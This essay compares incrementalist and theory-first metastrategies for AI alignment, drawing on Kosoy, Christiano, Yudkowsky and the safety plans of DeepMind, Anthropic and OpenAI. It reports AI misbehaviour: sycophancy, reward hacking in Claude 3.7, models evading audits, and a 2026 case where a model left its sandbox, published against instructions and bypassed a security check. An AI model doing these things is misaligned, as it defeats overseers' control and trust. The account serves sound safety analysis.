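# The incrementalist approach to AI safety and its critics

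## What an alignment metastrategy is, and how the dispute began

In the incrementalist approach to AI safety, developers find a way to make a system more capable, work out how to make the new system safe, check whether they have succeeded, and only then look for the next advance. Some frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, present a version of this as their plan. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, named it the "incrementalist metastrategy" in a 2023 post. She argued that it is a poor plan even when a lab carries it out well, and that the labs do not carry it out.

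An ordinary product update illustrates the disagreement. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a new version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users then flooded social media with examples, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy before later releases, and went on to train stronger models.

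Supporters of incrementalism can cite this as an example of their method, since the fault came to light early, OpenAI reversed it within days, and the company gained a test it had lacked. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University told Fortune that a full remedy would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Critics see a lab that fixed what its customers noticed. They argue that the hard part of the problem is the faults no customer would complain about, and that a lab keeps putting that part off when it ships, patches and trains a stronger model.

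The same disagreement applies to a more recent case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but a critic could as easily conclude that the tests lag behind the models.

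### Alignment, prosaic alignment and transformative AI

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad definition of AI safety: a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. It argues against reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems, as researchers in the field commonly do. The dispute over incrementalism involves both current and future systems, because incrementalists expect work on today's systems to help make future ones safe, and their critics doubt that it will help enough.

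Alignment is a narrower idea. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He compared it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant may buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the error lies in the assistant's knowledge, not the motive. This definition is hard to apply to the flattering GPT-4o. The model may have had a mistaken picture of what people wanted, or training may have produced a system that sought approval whatever people wanted, and the text could be identical in both cases. Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise and thought it unclear how words such as "motive" apply to an AI system. In the dispute over incrementalism, alignment has to cover what a system does when nobody is watching,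 or when it could get away with something else, and everyday use reveals least about those situations.

Prosaic alignment means aligning AI built with today's kind of machine learning, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Christiano set out the idea in 2016, when he estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that people would reach human-level AI with no qualitatively new insight into how intelligence works. He did not think anyone yet knew how to align such a system. He wanted researchers to start at once rather than wait until the problem arose, since they already knew most of what they would know when the system arrived. Incrementalists take up the alignment of each new design after its capabilities appear, whereas Christiano was asking for work years ahead, so a person can work on prosaic alignment without being an incrementalist. Kosoy linked the two only loosely, writing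 that adherents of prosaic alignment "more or less" favour the incrementalist plan.

The stakes come from transformative AI, a term Karnofsky (2016) used in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed tests was whether AI could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, without help and for roughly what a person would cost. The term is looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. A system that sped up scientific research enough might transform the world while lacking many human abilities. In Kosoy's view, any plan has to succeed before somebody builds transformative AI that is not aligned.

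### Prosers and Poets

The disagreement predates Kosoy's name for it. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, thought that prosaic alignment was probably infeasible and that developers would first need to understand intelligence far more deeply. Christiano replied that year that nobody could be confident it was infeasible, because that would require ruling out every solution anyone might find. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, since the world would then have to rely on coordination among developers to prevent a catastrophe.

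AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes another difference over what sort of AI to aim for. Christiano cared more about making aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for a system with very narrow capabilities. MIRI's aim makes most sense if someone can hold back unaligned competitors in the meantime.

Before her post on metastrategies, Kosoy reviewed Christiano's published list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. She gave the two camps names that she hoped were too ridiculous for anyone to rally to. "Prosers", named after prosaic alignment, tend to be optimistic, to expect AI to improve gradually, and to value experiments that reproduce a problem in the laboratory so that researchers can revise the design until the problem goes away. "Poets" tend to be pessimistic, to expect sudden jumps, and to value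 theory that addresses a problem before any existing system displays it. She placed Christiano and most people in industry safety groups among the Prosers, and Yudkowsky and herself among the Poets. She added that almost nobody thinks either experiments or theory completely worthless.

Yudkowsky objected to the name and to the description. He thinks that even clever theory will fail to solve alignment, and that experiments on systems weak enough to be safe will not carry over to dangerous ones, so humanity should "back off and augment" its own intelligence before going further. Kosoy amended her text to call him only a "sort-of" Poet. The correction matters for the whole dispute because a person can distrust the incrementalists' experiments without having faith in theory.

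*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on 17 semi-structured interviews about AI safety strategy, gives another reason to treat the camps as rough groupings. Many respondents held what the interviewer called traditional views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to these views than expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate the size of each faction, but they are enough to show that people who share a label can disagree considerably.

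### Strategies and metastrategies

Kosoy came to think that her review had treated the plan behind prosaic alignment too sloppily, and she wrote the 2023 post to try to do better. She uses "strategy" to mean a high-level approach to the technical problem of alignment, such as value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and pursues it, or delegating alignment research to AI. A metastrategy is a high-level approach to finding a solution to that problem in time. It determines, for example, whether theory comes before experiment and whether capability research continues in the meantime.

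One strategy can therefore serve more than one metastrategy. Researchers could try value learning on each new model as it appears, or wait until a theory lets them predict the results. Kosoy finds value learning promising but rejects incrementalism. Delegation fits incrementalism better, since it needs AI already capable of doing research. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* expresses the belief that people can use AI's growing intelligence to align superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but concedes that this is "not yet proven". Kosoy acknowledges that her line between levels is partly arbitrary, because there are many degrees of detail between a general direction and a solution that somebody could build.

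She described four metastrategies:

- The incrementalist metastrategy is to find an advance in capability by any means, align the new system, validate the result and repeat, and to deploy an AI defence system (aligned AI, or some other means, that can prevent or stop dangerous unaligned AI) once current capabilities allow it.
- The conservative metastrategy is to halt capability work as far as possible, develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and test that theory in small steps that carry little risk.
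- The Butlerian metastrategy is to postpone transformative AI indefinitely, which means creating the defence system without its help.
- The transhumanist metastrategy is to halt AI work as far as possible, find a way to raise human intelligence substantially, and leave the rest of the problem to the people who result.

Kosoy prefers the conservative metastrategy. The Butlerian one, named after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, has few advocates. She includes it mainly as one end of a scale on which most other plans can be placed, according to how far and for how long they rely on stopping irresponsible research. She attributes the transhumanist metastrategy to Yudkowsky and doubts it, partly because she expects raising the intelligence of adults to be harder than aligning AI. She would still be content to see people pursue it alongside the conservative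 plan, since it does not advance AI capability. A commenter was more critical, pointing out that ordinary people are not aligned with one another. The commenter argued that decent pay and capable police keep the peace among rough equals but would not restrain people who had become far more intelligent than everyone else.

The labs have stated the incrementalist idea in their own words. OpenAI writes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have described a process in which they return to an earlier step if they find substantial warning signs of misalignment. MIRI, an old opponent of the idea, still disputes it. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on unproven assumptions, and says the company should take responsibility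 for proving them.

### Complaints about the classification

One reader of Kosoy's post thought the four headings might be too simple to help at all, and listed proposals that do not fit under any of them without losing something. The list included Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model and Yoshua Bengio's combination of an "AI pure scientist" with proposals for governance. This objection is partly mistaken, because several of the items, such as OpenAI's agenda of building an AI that does alignment research, are strategies in Kosoy's sense and need not correspond one to one with metastrategies.

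The same reader made the better point that the headings leave out organisational, governance and political strategy, which might combine with technical plans in many ways. Kosoy's scheme does include some politics. The conservative plan begins with a halt to capability work, and incrementalism as she describes it needs either secrecy or government policy to keep reckless developers from exploiting each advance. But she doesn't explain how anyone would achieve these things. Joe Carlsmith covers the non-technical side of the problem at greater length in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He separates the difficulty of the technical problem from the competence of the civilisation that faces it, and lists restraint on capabilities as a separate factor alongside progress in safety and the evaluation of risk.

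Another commenter argued that the conservative metastrategy combines two separate choices, taking longer and relying on mathematics. A civilisation could slow down and spend the time on experiments or psychology. None of the four headings describes that position, although Kosoy allows for it. In her earlier review, she wrote that researchers still had much to learn from theory and from experiments on existing algorithms.

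The reader who wanted governance in the picture also complained about fairness, and asked Kosoy to criticise the conservative plan, her favourite, as closely as the others. She had given three problems with incrementalism and three reasons for pessimism about transhumanism, but only one main way the conservative plan could fail, which is that somebody else builds unaligned transformative AI first. She had said that she would not argue for the plan there. The imbalance does not make her objections to incrementalism wrong, but it leaves the comparison unfinished, since a plan can have serious faults and still be better than the alternatives.

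### Design and implementation

Kosoy divides her criticism of incrementalism into "design" and "implementation". Design concerns the best version of the plan, as a careful and honest lab would carry it out. Implementation concerns what labs do in practice, including labs that say they follow the plan.

Her remarks on secrecy show the difference between objecting to the plan's design and objecting to its implementation. Under design, she argues that a lab should keep a newly found capability secret until it has finished aligning the system that has it, unless government policy holds everyone else back. Otherwise irresponsible developers will build further advances on it. Either safeguard would take major institutional and political work, so the plan is in difficulty even if a responsible lab carries it out. Under implementation, she observes that labs share many technical details, do not select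 employees for outstanding trustworthiness, and may lose knowledge to other companies through their staff, whatever agreements those staff have signed. She also doubts that the labs' computer security is very good. Even if one lab corrected all of these faults, the objection to the design would remain, because another lab might not correct them.

Conversely, if a company skipped its safety checks whenever a release date was near, that would be a reason to regulate it or distrust its promises, but it wouldn't show whether a company that did make the checks would end up with aligned AI. In one of her objections, that progress may be unpredictable, Kosoy doesn't distinguish between whether the strategy works and whether companies follow it. In 2023, she thought labs had defended incrementalism for only a few years, and few large surprises had tested them.

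Her main criticism about implementation is that labs do only as much safety work as the current product needs. She wrote that labs follow an "economic criterion", by which an AI counts as aligned once it behaves well enough to be a profitable product. If she is right, the labs' record is poor evidence about whether incrementalism works, because they have not been trying it.

The separation is not complete. A plan is worse if no company under competitive pressure would follow it, and Kosoy herself counts political difficulty against the design of incrementalism. The same standard counts against the conservative metastrategy, which begins with a general halt that nobody has managed to bring about. It would be unfair to compare a theory-first programme as its supporters imagine it with incrementalism as companies practise it.

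## The case for making AI safe one step at a time

Kosoy wrote out the incrementalist metastrategy as a loop of six steps:

1. Find an advance in AI capability. The lab starts from its best existing system and may use any means, including trial and error. It ends with a more capable design that it does not yet know how to align.
2. Find a way to align the new design. Kosoy specifies that the lab should favour solutions it expects to keep working as capabilities grow. It ends with a trained system that it hopes is aligned.
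3. Validate the alignment. The lab tests how the system behaves and examines it with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a model. It ends with a verdict and, if the verdict is bad, some evidence about what went wrong.
4. If validation fails, take that evidence back to step 2 and try again.
5. If validation succeeds, deploy an AI defence system, provided that current capabilities allow it.
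6. Go back to step 1, this time starting from a system that the lab knows how to align.

Most of the safety argument depends on the rule in step 4. A lab whose system fails validation must return to step 2, and Kosoy sets no limit on how often. The lab may not look for the next advance until the repair is done, however long that takes. A lab that follows this rule is never more than one advance ahead of what it can align, so any new fault should appear in a system only somewhat stronger than one it has already made safe. It loses this protection if it trains a stronger successor while repairing a fault, even if every repair works.

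The six steps do not include release to customers, and the only deployment Kosoy mentions is of the defence system. In practice, the labs also release products along the way, and to varying degrees they count what happens in ordinary use as part of validation.

### Learning while failure is cheap

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) defended learning by trial and error against Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He agreed with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time a system is capable enough that nobody could undo a failure. But he argued that they can learn from failures before then. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions. He expected work on these to give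 them a lot of feedback about what works, much as in ordinary research and development.

Deception is the hardest case for this view, since a system that deliberately looks aligned would also conceal its other faults. Christiano answered that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, they will never reach the remaining problems, but solving it will make those problems visible so that they can work on them.

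He was also sceptical that an AI would hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. He argued that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hold back. By the time an AI can design molecular machines, he expected people to have seen an earlier one do something slightly less impressive. Because developers also keep training a system as its intelligence increases, he thought they would not have to extend an alignment method from a weak system to a very strong one in a single step.

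AI could also help with the research. Christiano expected AI to make small contributions by proposing ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he thought, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He conceded that this doesn't remove the problem, since if people can't solve alignment, it is fair to ask why AI systems would. But he argued that AI would speed up safety work as well as capabilities, so self-improving AI need not outrun all attempts to control it.

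A lab that relies on AI for alignment ideas needs people who can judge those ideas. Yudkowsky doubted that people could. Christiano replied that checking a proposal is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. For example, many people can follow a mathematical proof that they could never have found. If alignment is similar, human researchers could supervise AI systems more inventive than themselves. Christiano's evidence was practical experience in other fields. Whether alignment is like those fields is one of the main points in dispute.

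He saw no need for the kind of single decisive act that Kosoy's step 5 might suggest. He thought aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI can do, and taking opportunities that an unaligned system might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

Christiano headed his disagreements "mostly stated without argument", so they are better read as considered judgements than as demonstrations. Some of his agreements with Yudkowsky also count against relying on the loop. He thought companies would probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force anyone to solve it until it was too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific problem much less. He also thought that no current plan was likely to work without major revision,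 but that it would still be better to start with one that looks workable on paper.

### DeepMind: safeguards that are ready in time

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the safety plan of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. They focus on "severe harm", meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. For most risks of a new technology, they recommend "observe and mitigate", in which developers release it in stages, watch for harm and then tighten the safeguards. They reject this policy for severe harm because waiting for the first case would be too dangerous. For example, Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

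Precautions taken early rest on little evidence and may prove useless or do harm. Shah and colleagues therefore prepare for dangers that foreseeable improvements in AI could bring and leave more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence, for later research.

Shah and colleagues prefer this to a theory-first programme mainly because of timing. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030. They want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that a lab could put in place quickly if it had to, so they focus on methods that fit the way developers already train models. They grant that other methods could give more robust and general theoretical guarantees. But it is unclear that those guarantees will be ready in time, whereas cruder, empirical methods will be ready sooner, "with rough edges". The argument is weaker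 the further off powerful AI is. Shah and colleagues also think it worth investing in slower research that could provide more safety, including agent foundations, the field Kosoy's mathematical work belongs to.

The plan also relies on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. They assume that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase relatively gradually. The assumption limits how much capability each increase in inputs produces, but not how fast progress happens. If AI systems took over most research and multiplied the effort going into it, ten years' progress might happen in one year without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues consider such a runaway acceleration plausible.

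Incrementalists value continuous progress because it lets a lab test its methods repeatedly and discover mistaken assumptions as capabilities grow. The lab can also prepare for the next few increases in scale without needing a method that works for arbitrarily powerful AI. Incrementalists admit that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

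The lab uses two kinds of safeguards. First, it tries to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Second, in case training fails, the lab limits the model's access and monitors what it does.

DeepMind would show that a model is safe by writing a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For 2025 models, Shah and colleagues thought it was enough to show that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried, but they warned that this kind of argument might soon stop applying. They were far from able to certify a model by understanding how it works. They described the whole plan as a research agenda with many open problems.

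### Anthropic: catching and correcting mistakes

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by a researcher at Anthropic, makes a more openly improvised proposal. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay argues that a lab might be able to catch and fix a misaligned model even if it doesn't know how to align one reliably.

The lab fine-tunes a model and audits it at several points, using many methods in parallel. If an audit turns up a warning sign, staff look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again. After release, they keep monitoring the model and look for causes again if new warnings appear. This fills in steps 2 to 4 of Kosoy's loop and adds that if attempts keep failing in the same ways, the lab should give up, change its plans and explain as well as it can why alignment seems out of reach.

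The author hypothesizes that the warnings will probably stop after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model that no longer sets any off is very likely to be aligned. A lab can observe whether the warnings stop. Establishing that their absence means alignment is much harder, because a model that had become good at evading the audits would also set off no warnings.

The case for expecting success is that a system of roughly human ability would find it very hard to evade detection. No single detection method is reliable enough, but the author thinks half a dozen good ones together would suffice. A misaligned model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its internal workings or written reasoning, and tell real opportunities from many staged ones. The author reports essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This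 is only moderately reassuring, because a case that everybody missed would not be on record.

Its one example from the development of a commercial model is Claude 3.7. Partly trained versions showed reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning they exploited flaws in how training scored them instead of doing the work. Anthropic changed its fine-tuning, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

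The author acknowledges that repeated retraining can weaken the tests, because each time a lab retrains a model until it passes, it may have selected one that escapes detection. Having more tests reduces this risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each test misses a misaligned model one time in three and that the tests fail independently. A lab that kept producing misaligned models would need nine attempts on average before one passed two tests, and 729 before one passed six. The author similarly estimates that a handful of rounds of retraining could defeat two or three tests, while an excellent full set might remain largely intact after thousands. Real tests might share a blind spot, which would reduce the advantage of having six. The author wants "red teams" of researchers to look for such weaknesses by deliberately building misaligned models designed to get past the whole set.

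Anthropic presents this as a way to "muddle through" without a deep understanding of alignment. The author expects that understanding to resemble today's machine-learning engineering more than aerospace engineering when the first human-level AI researchers arrive, and calls this "humbling and disconcerting". The argument for proceeding anyway is that theory is unlikely to mature in time and that competition makes it unsafe to count on a long wait. The proposal has an upper limit because both hypotheses become less likely to hold once systems reason much better than people. The author hopes that aligned AI researchers will be doing much of the safety work by then.

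### OpenAI: learning from use

OpenAI calls its version "iterative deployment", which means releasing increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use them. But its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said the company would act as if the risks were existential, and would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted.

OpenAI explained its reasoning in a fuller statement in March 2025. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive suddenly, at a single moment. On this view, a lab can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It later came to see the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, it concluded, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because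 use reveals dangers that do not appear in the laboratory and gives society time to adapt. OpenAI warned against assuming that current training produces alignment by default, and called lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release only things the model had made.

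Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in this statement (Fortune, 2025). He also argued that the statement tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about the burden of proof. Under Kosoy's loop, the lab must show that a system is aligned before it continues, so a system does not pass if the evidence is unclear.

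OpenAI became more cautious the following year. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour in training generalises to new situations. He thought they were unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, and inferred that the ability to check alignment by experiment is at present arguably even more important than the techniques for producing it. A supporter of the conservative metastrategy could agree that the theory is missing and conclude that the lab should stop until somebody develops one.

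Pachocki's best support for continuing is his observation that concrete progress on alignment had generally been tied to overall progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, became possible only after developers had built models that reason this way. He also thought powerful aligned AI would be needed to defend against other AI, which is the purpose of Kosoy's step 5. Even so, he did not believe any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

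The newest statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), followed a July attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research in a sealed environment, use by its own employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company said it had paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

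This is closer to Kosoy's step 4 than the 2025 statement was. But the review determines how widely OpenAI may use a given model, while Kosoy's rule is about when a lab may start on a more capable one. The standard of proof is also still developing. In September OpenAI described safety cases for training as "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and in November it listed them among the processes it had introduced.

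### How the three plans differ

Shah and colleagues considered their plan most similar to an earlier one from Anthropic, though theirs put more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They contrasted it with OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment research. They wanted AI to speed up that research where feasible, but did not make automation the main aim.

The labs also look for failures in different places. Anthropic's proposal relies mainly on audits before release, with monitoring afterwards as a backup. OpenAI has focused more on what happens when people use a model, although since the summer of 2026 it has done more to confine models before anyone uses them. DeepMind gives equal weight to the possibility that training has failed, and plans to prevent severe harm from a misaligned model.

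The Anthropic essay and Pachocki both doubt that theory can produce results soon. Shah and colleagues leave it out of their main plan for the same reason, though they would fund it as a long-term bet. None of the three labs claims that experiment would be the better route with unlimited time.

### One pass of the loop, July 2026

The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff and later restored is an example of the loop. The model was more persistent than earlier ones, and in spring 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry.

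Earlier models had usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which a lab runs a model, but this one often kept trying. In one case it got out of the sandbox and published its results on a public website, although it had been told to report them only inside the company. In another it bypassed a security check while trying to obtain other systems' solutions to the problem it was working on. OpenAI found that its existing controls were poorly suited to such a model because they judged one action at a time, and a series of actions that each looked acceptable could lead to a result nobody would have approved.

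During the pause, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause the session and alert the user, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect. With the new safeguards running, staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring access, the company reported no serious circumvention.

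Much of this fits Kosoy's description. OpenAI had a new capability (step 1), found during use that its alignment was inadequate (step 3), went back to improve the alignment (steps 4 and 2), and tested again before restoring access. Failures in the first round also led to better tests for the second, as incrementalists say they should.

The case fits Kosoy's scheme less well in other respects. OpenAI's tests before internal use missed the problem, so employees discovered it while working with the model. The replay mainly measured whether the monitor would catch bad actions, and a model that still attempts them is not aligned in the sense that Kosoy's step 3 requires. OpenAI had a safer combination of model and monitor, which is closer to DeepMind's second line of defence. The replay was also small and could not reproduce every situation exactly, and OpenAI published no success rate for it.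 OpenAI describes reading the model's written reasoning but does not describe examining its internal workings, which is the other half of validation in Kosoy's scheme.

OpenAI did not say whether it held back work on stronger models during the repair, so it is unclear whether the company followed the rule that makes the loop safe in this episode. OpenAI also did not present the result as a defence system.

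The episode also includes a small breach of the secrecy that Kosoy asks of labs. The model published results that included an improved method for training small language models. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but other participants in the same public contest had already seen them. Six successive record entries cited the method, including one from a Claude model that another company was testing. The method concerned a minor benchmark, and nobody has suggested that its spread was dangerous, but outsiders were building on it before its source had passed validation.

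### What has to be true for the approach to work

The incremental approach depends on serious failures showing up early, while people can still recover from them. They might appear in a weaker model or among a small group of users, as they did at OpenAI. Christiano expects AI to display its abilities as it acquires them, and DeepMind assumes continuity. Both are reasons to expect serious failures to show up early. The approach can still work despite some surprises, as long as none comes on the first critical try.

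A lab must also be able to check whether its fixes worked. A model that has stopped misbehaving may have changed its aims, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's proposal depends on using a varied set of audits to tell these apart. Christiano's hope for AI-assisted research depends on whether people can recognise a good alignment technique when an AI offers one.

Finally, developers need enough time to make the repairs. The Anthropic essay concedes that a single correction might mean discarding much of an expensive training run, and that the plan then works only if competitors and regulators give developers as long as they need. Even if progress is continuous, several advances could arrive in the time that one repair takes now if AI research accelerates as Shah and colleagues think it might. They propose giving AI systems more of the safety work, but a lab would first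 need systems it could trust or closely supervise.

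## The case for understanding AI before building it

The conservative metastrategy puts theory before capable systems. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy*, the 2023 post that named both approaches, Kosoy set it out in five steps:

1. Stop all work on AI capability outside this process, as far as possible.
2. Develop the mathematical theory of intelligent agents until researchers can propose adequate alignment methods with high confidence. Ideally, they solve the problems in an order that leaves results with direct uses for capability until as late as possible.
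3. Test the theory by experiment, with tests that carry as little risk as possible if the theory contains errors or its assumptions fail in practice.
4. If the tests reveal problems, go back to step 2.
5. Run gradually more ambitious tests in the same way, until it is possible to deploy an AI defence system.

Both plans include tests, a rule for going back after a failure, and a defence system at the end. But an incrementalist lab starts testing once it has a capable system and tries to find out how it behaves, whereas conservative researchers start with a prediction and build something small to check it. Kosoy thinks that experiments are especially valuable when researchers have a theory they can use to interpret the results and extend them to new cases, and that AI research badly lacks one.

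The halt comes first because the theory may take a long time. Some people expect alignment research to speed up once misaligned AI is close, since the best researchers will then have a real system to study and more funding. *A note about differential technological development* replies that this assumes alignment needs little serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Its examples of hard theoretical advances are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. If alignment needs advances like these, hiring more people later will not make up for lost years.

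Results useful for capability come late in step 2 because a theory of what makes an agent capable would also help people who would build one carelessly. Under the condition in step 3, a test's safety can't depend on the theory being tested. For example, researchers who expect a design to stay within its limits would still give it too little computing power to do damage if they were wrong.

Theorists can also identify a failure before any system shows it. Christiano pointed out a problem with an idealised predictor that weighs every possible explanation of its data and favours simple ones. Some of those explanations could contain agents with their own goals, whose choices would then influence the predictions. Kosoy attributes the problem to the predictor giving its own point of view a special status, and says that agents built on her theory arguably avoid it.

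### What a competent civilisation would do

Kosoy's broadest argument is that a competent civilisation would follow the conservative plan. Such a civilisation would not take unnecessary risks with its long-term future, and the plan seems to be the only one that leads to a good long-term outcome without them. She compares the present course to a company's plan to set off a controlled supernova near the solar system and steer the blast away from Earth, using technology whose theory nobody understands.

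The conclusion applies to a civilisation that can decide together to stop. Kosoy calls the argument only suggestive and concedes that it doesn't prove the conservative plan is best in the actual world. Someone could accept the argument and still think that a lab that stopped alone would only fall behind.

A commenter objected that "competent" hides an assumption about values. The commenter argued that a civilisation would choose the conservative plan only if it cared about the distant future and was roughly utilitarian, which people tend not to be. But the argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because if unaligned AI might kill everyone alive, people who care only about the present generation also have a reason to be careful. Values make more difference to how long a civilisation would wait. People who cared only about the present generation might accept some risk of disaster to get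 AI's medical benefits sooner, and would then disagree with Kosoy about which risks are unnecessary.

### Narrow targets and blind selection

Kosoy takes another argument from Yudkowsky. If a rocket's designers overlook something important, the oversight is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. Similarly, people flourish in only a small share of the futures that powerful AI could bring about, so an overlooked factor is more likely to lead away from those futures than towards them. There are probably many such factors, because researchers don't know what determines how deep-learning systems generalise from their training. Kosoy concludes that people should worry even if nobody has a strong argument that any particular problem will be fatal.

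The case for understanding AI first depends heavily on how narrow the target is. The commenter who questioned "competent" said that claims about the fragility of human values rest on intuition, and that the opposite conclusion is just as easy to argue for. An incrementalist could add that engineers learned to build reliable rockets partly from the failures of unreliable ones. The case is strongest for a failure that nobody could recover from, and weaker for mistakes in systems that people can still switch off. It also applies to theorists, who may leave out something important too, so the tests in step 3 have to be safe even if the theory is wrong.

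Another objection is that labs find more capable systems by trying many designs and keeping those that perform best, whether or not anyone understands them. Kosoy's main worry about this is mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system pursues a goal that its designers never specified. Making and carrying out plans helps with almost any task, so training may produce a system that plans. Its goal may differ from the one that training rewards, but it would still behave well during training, because training would otherwise change or discard it. After release, it could behave differently.

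Kosoy thinks this is more worrying when more of a system's abilities come from brute force rather than principled design. People who understood how agents work could design one with a goal they knew how to specify, although they would still have to find a suitable goal. She compares the incrementalists' reasons for working on opaque systems to the dubious rationale for gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to learn about them.

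### Whether mathematics is the right tool

The same commenter made a more basic objection, doubting that anyone could work mathematically "all the way from atoms to human values" in a form that a developer could use. The commenter was also unsure whether a precise definition of agency would help a developer get a real system to do what people like. The commenter saw some "physics envy" in alignment research and thought that more useful work would come from machine learning, computer science and psychology, which use mathematics but don't depend heavily on rigorous proof. The commenter also thought that deep-learning systems are no harder to interpret than systems built on logic or probability. If that is right, a system designed from Kosoy's theory might be as opaque as a deep-learning system.

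Another reader asked whether the practices of those fields show that people can make friendly AI without much rigour, or that the fields are not mature enough to make it. The commenter agreed that the practices don't show which approach to AI is right, but maintained that nobody has evidence for a mathematical approach either.

Kosoy answers people who doubt that her theory is possible by saying that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else. This is a good reason to fund the attempt, but it leaves open how long people should continue if they make little progress. She also rejects the idea that reasoning is like formal proof, and thinks that much of MIRI's research rests on this mistake. In her view, people and machines reason by experimenting, building models to explain the results, and using the models to decide what to do next. A theory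 of agents would have to describe that process, so the commenter's picture of deriving values from atoms doesn't fit her aims very well.

The commenter also reported that Yudkowsky, whose arguments had made the case for mathematics, thought a fresh start with better mathematics was more than 99 per cent likely to fail. If so, less rigorous methods would probably have better odds. Neither Yudkowsky's estimate nor Kosoy's is based on a completed theory, but Kosoy is more optimistic, partly because she expects transformative AI to take longer to arrive and partly because she has more hope for her own research.

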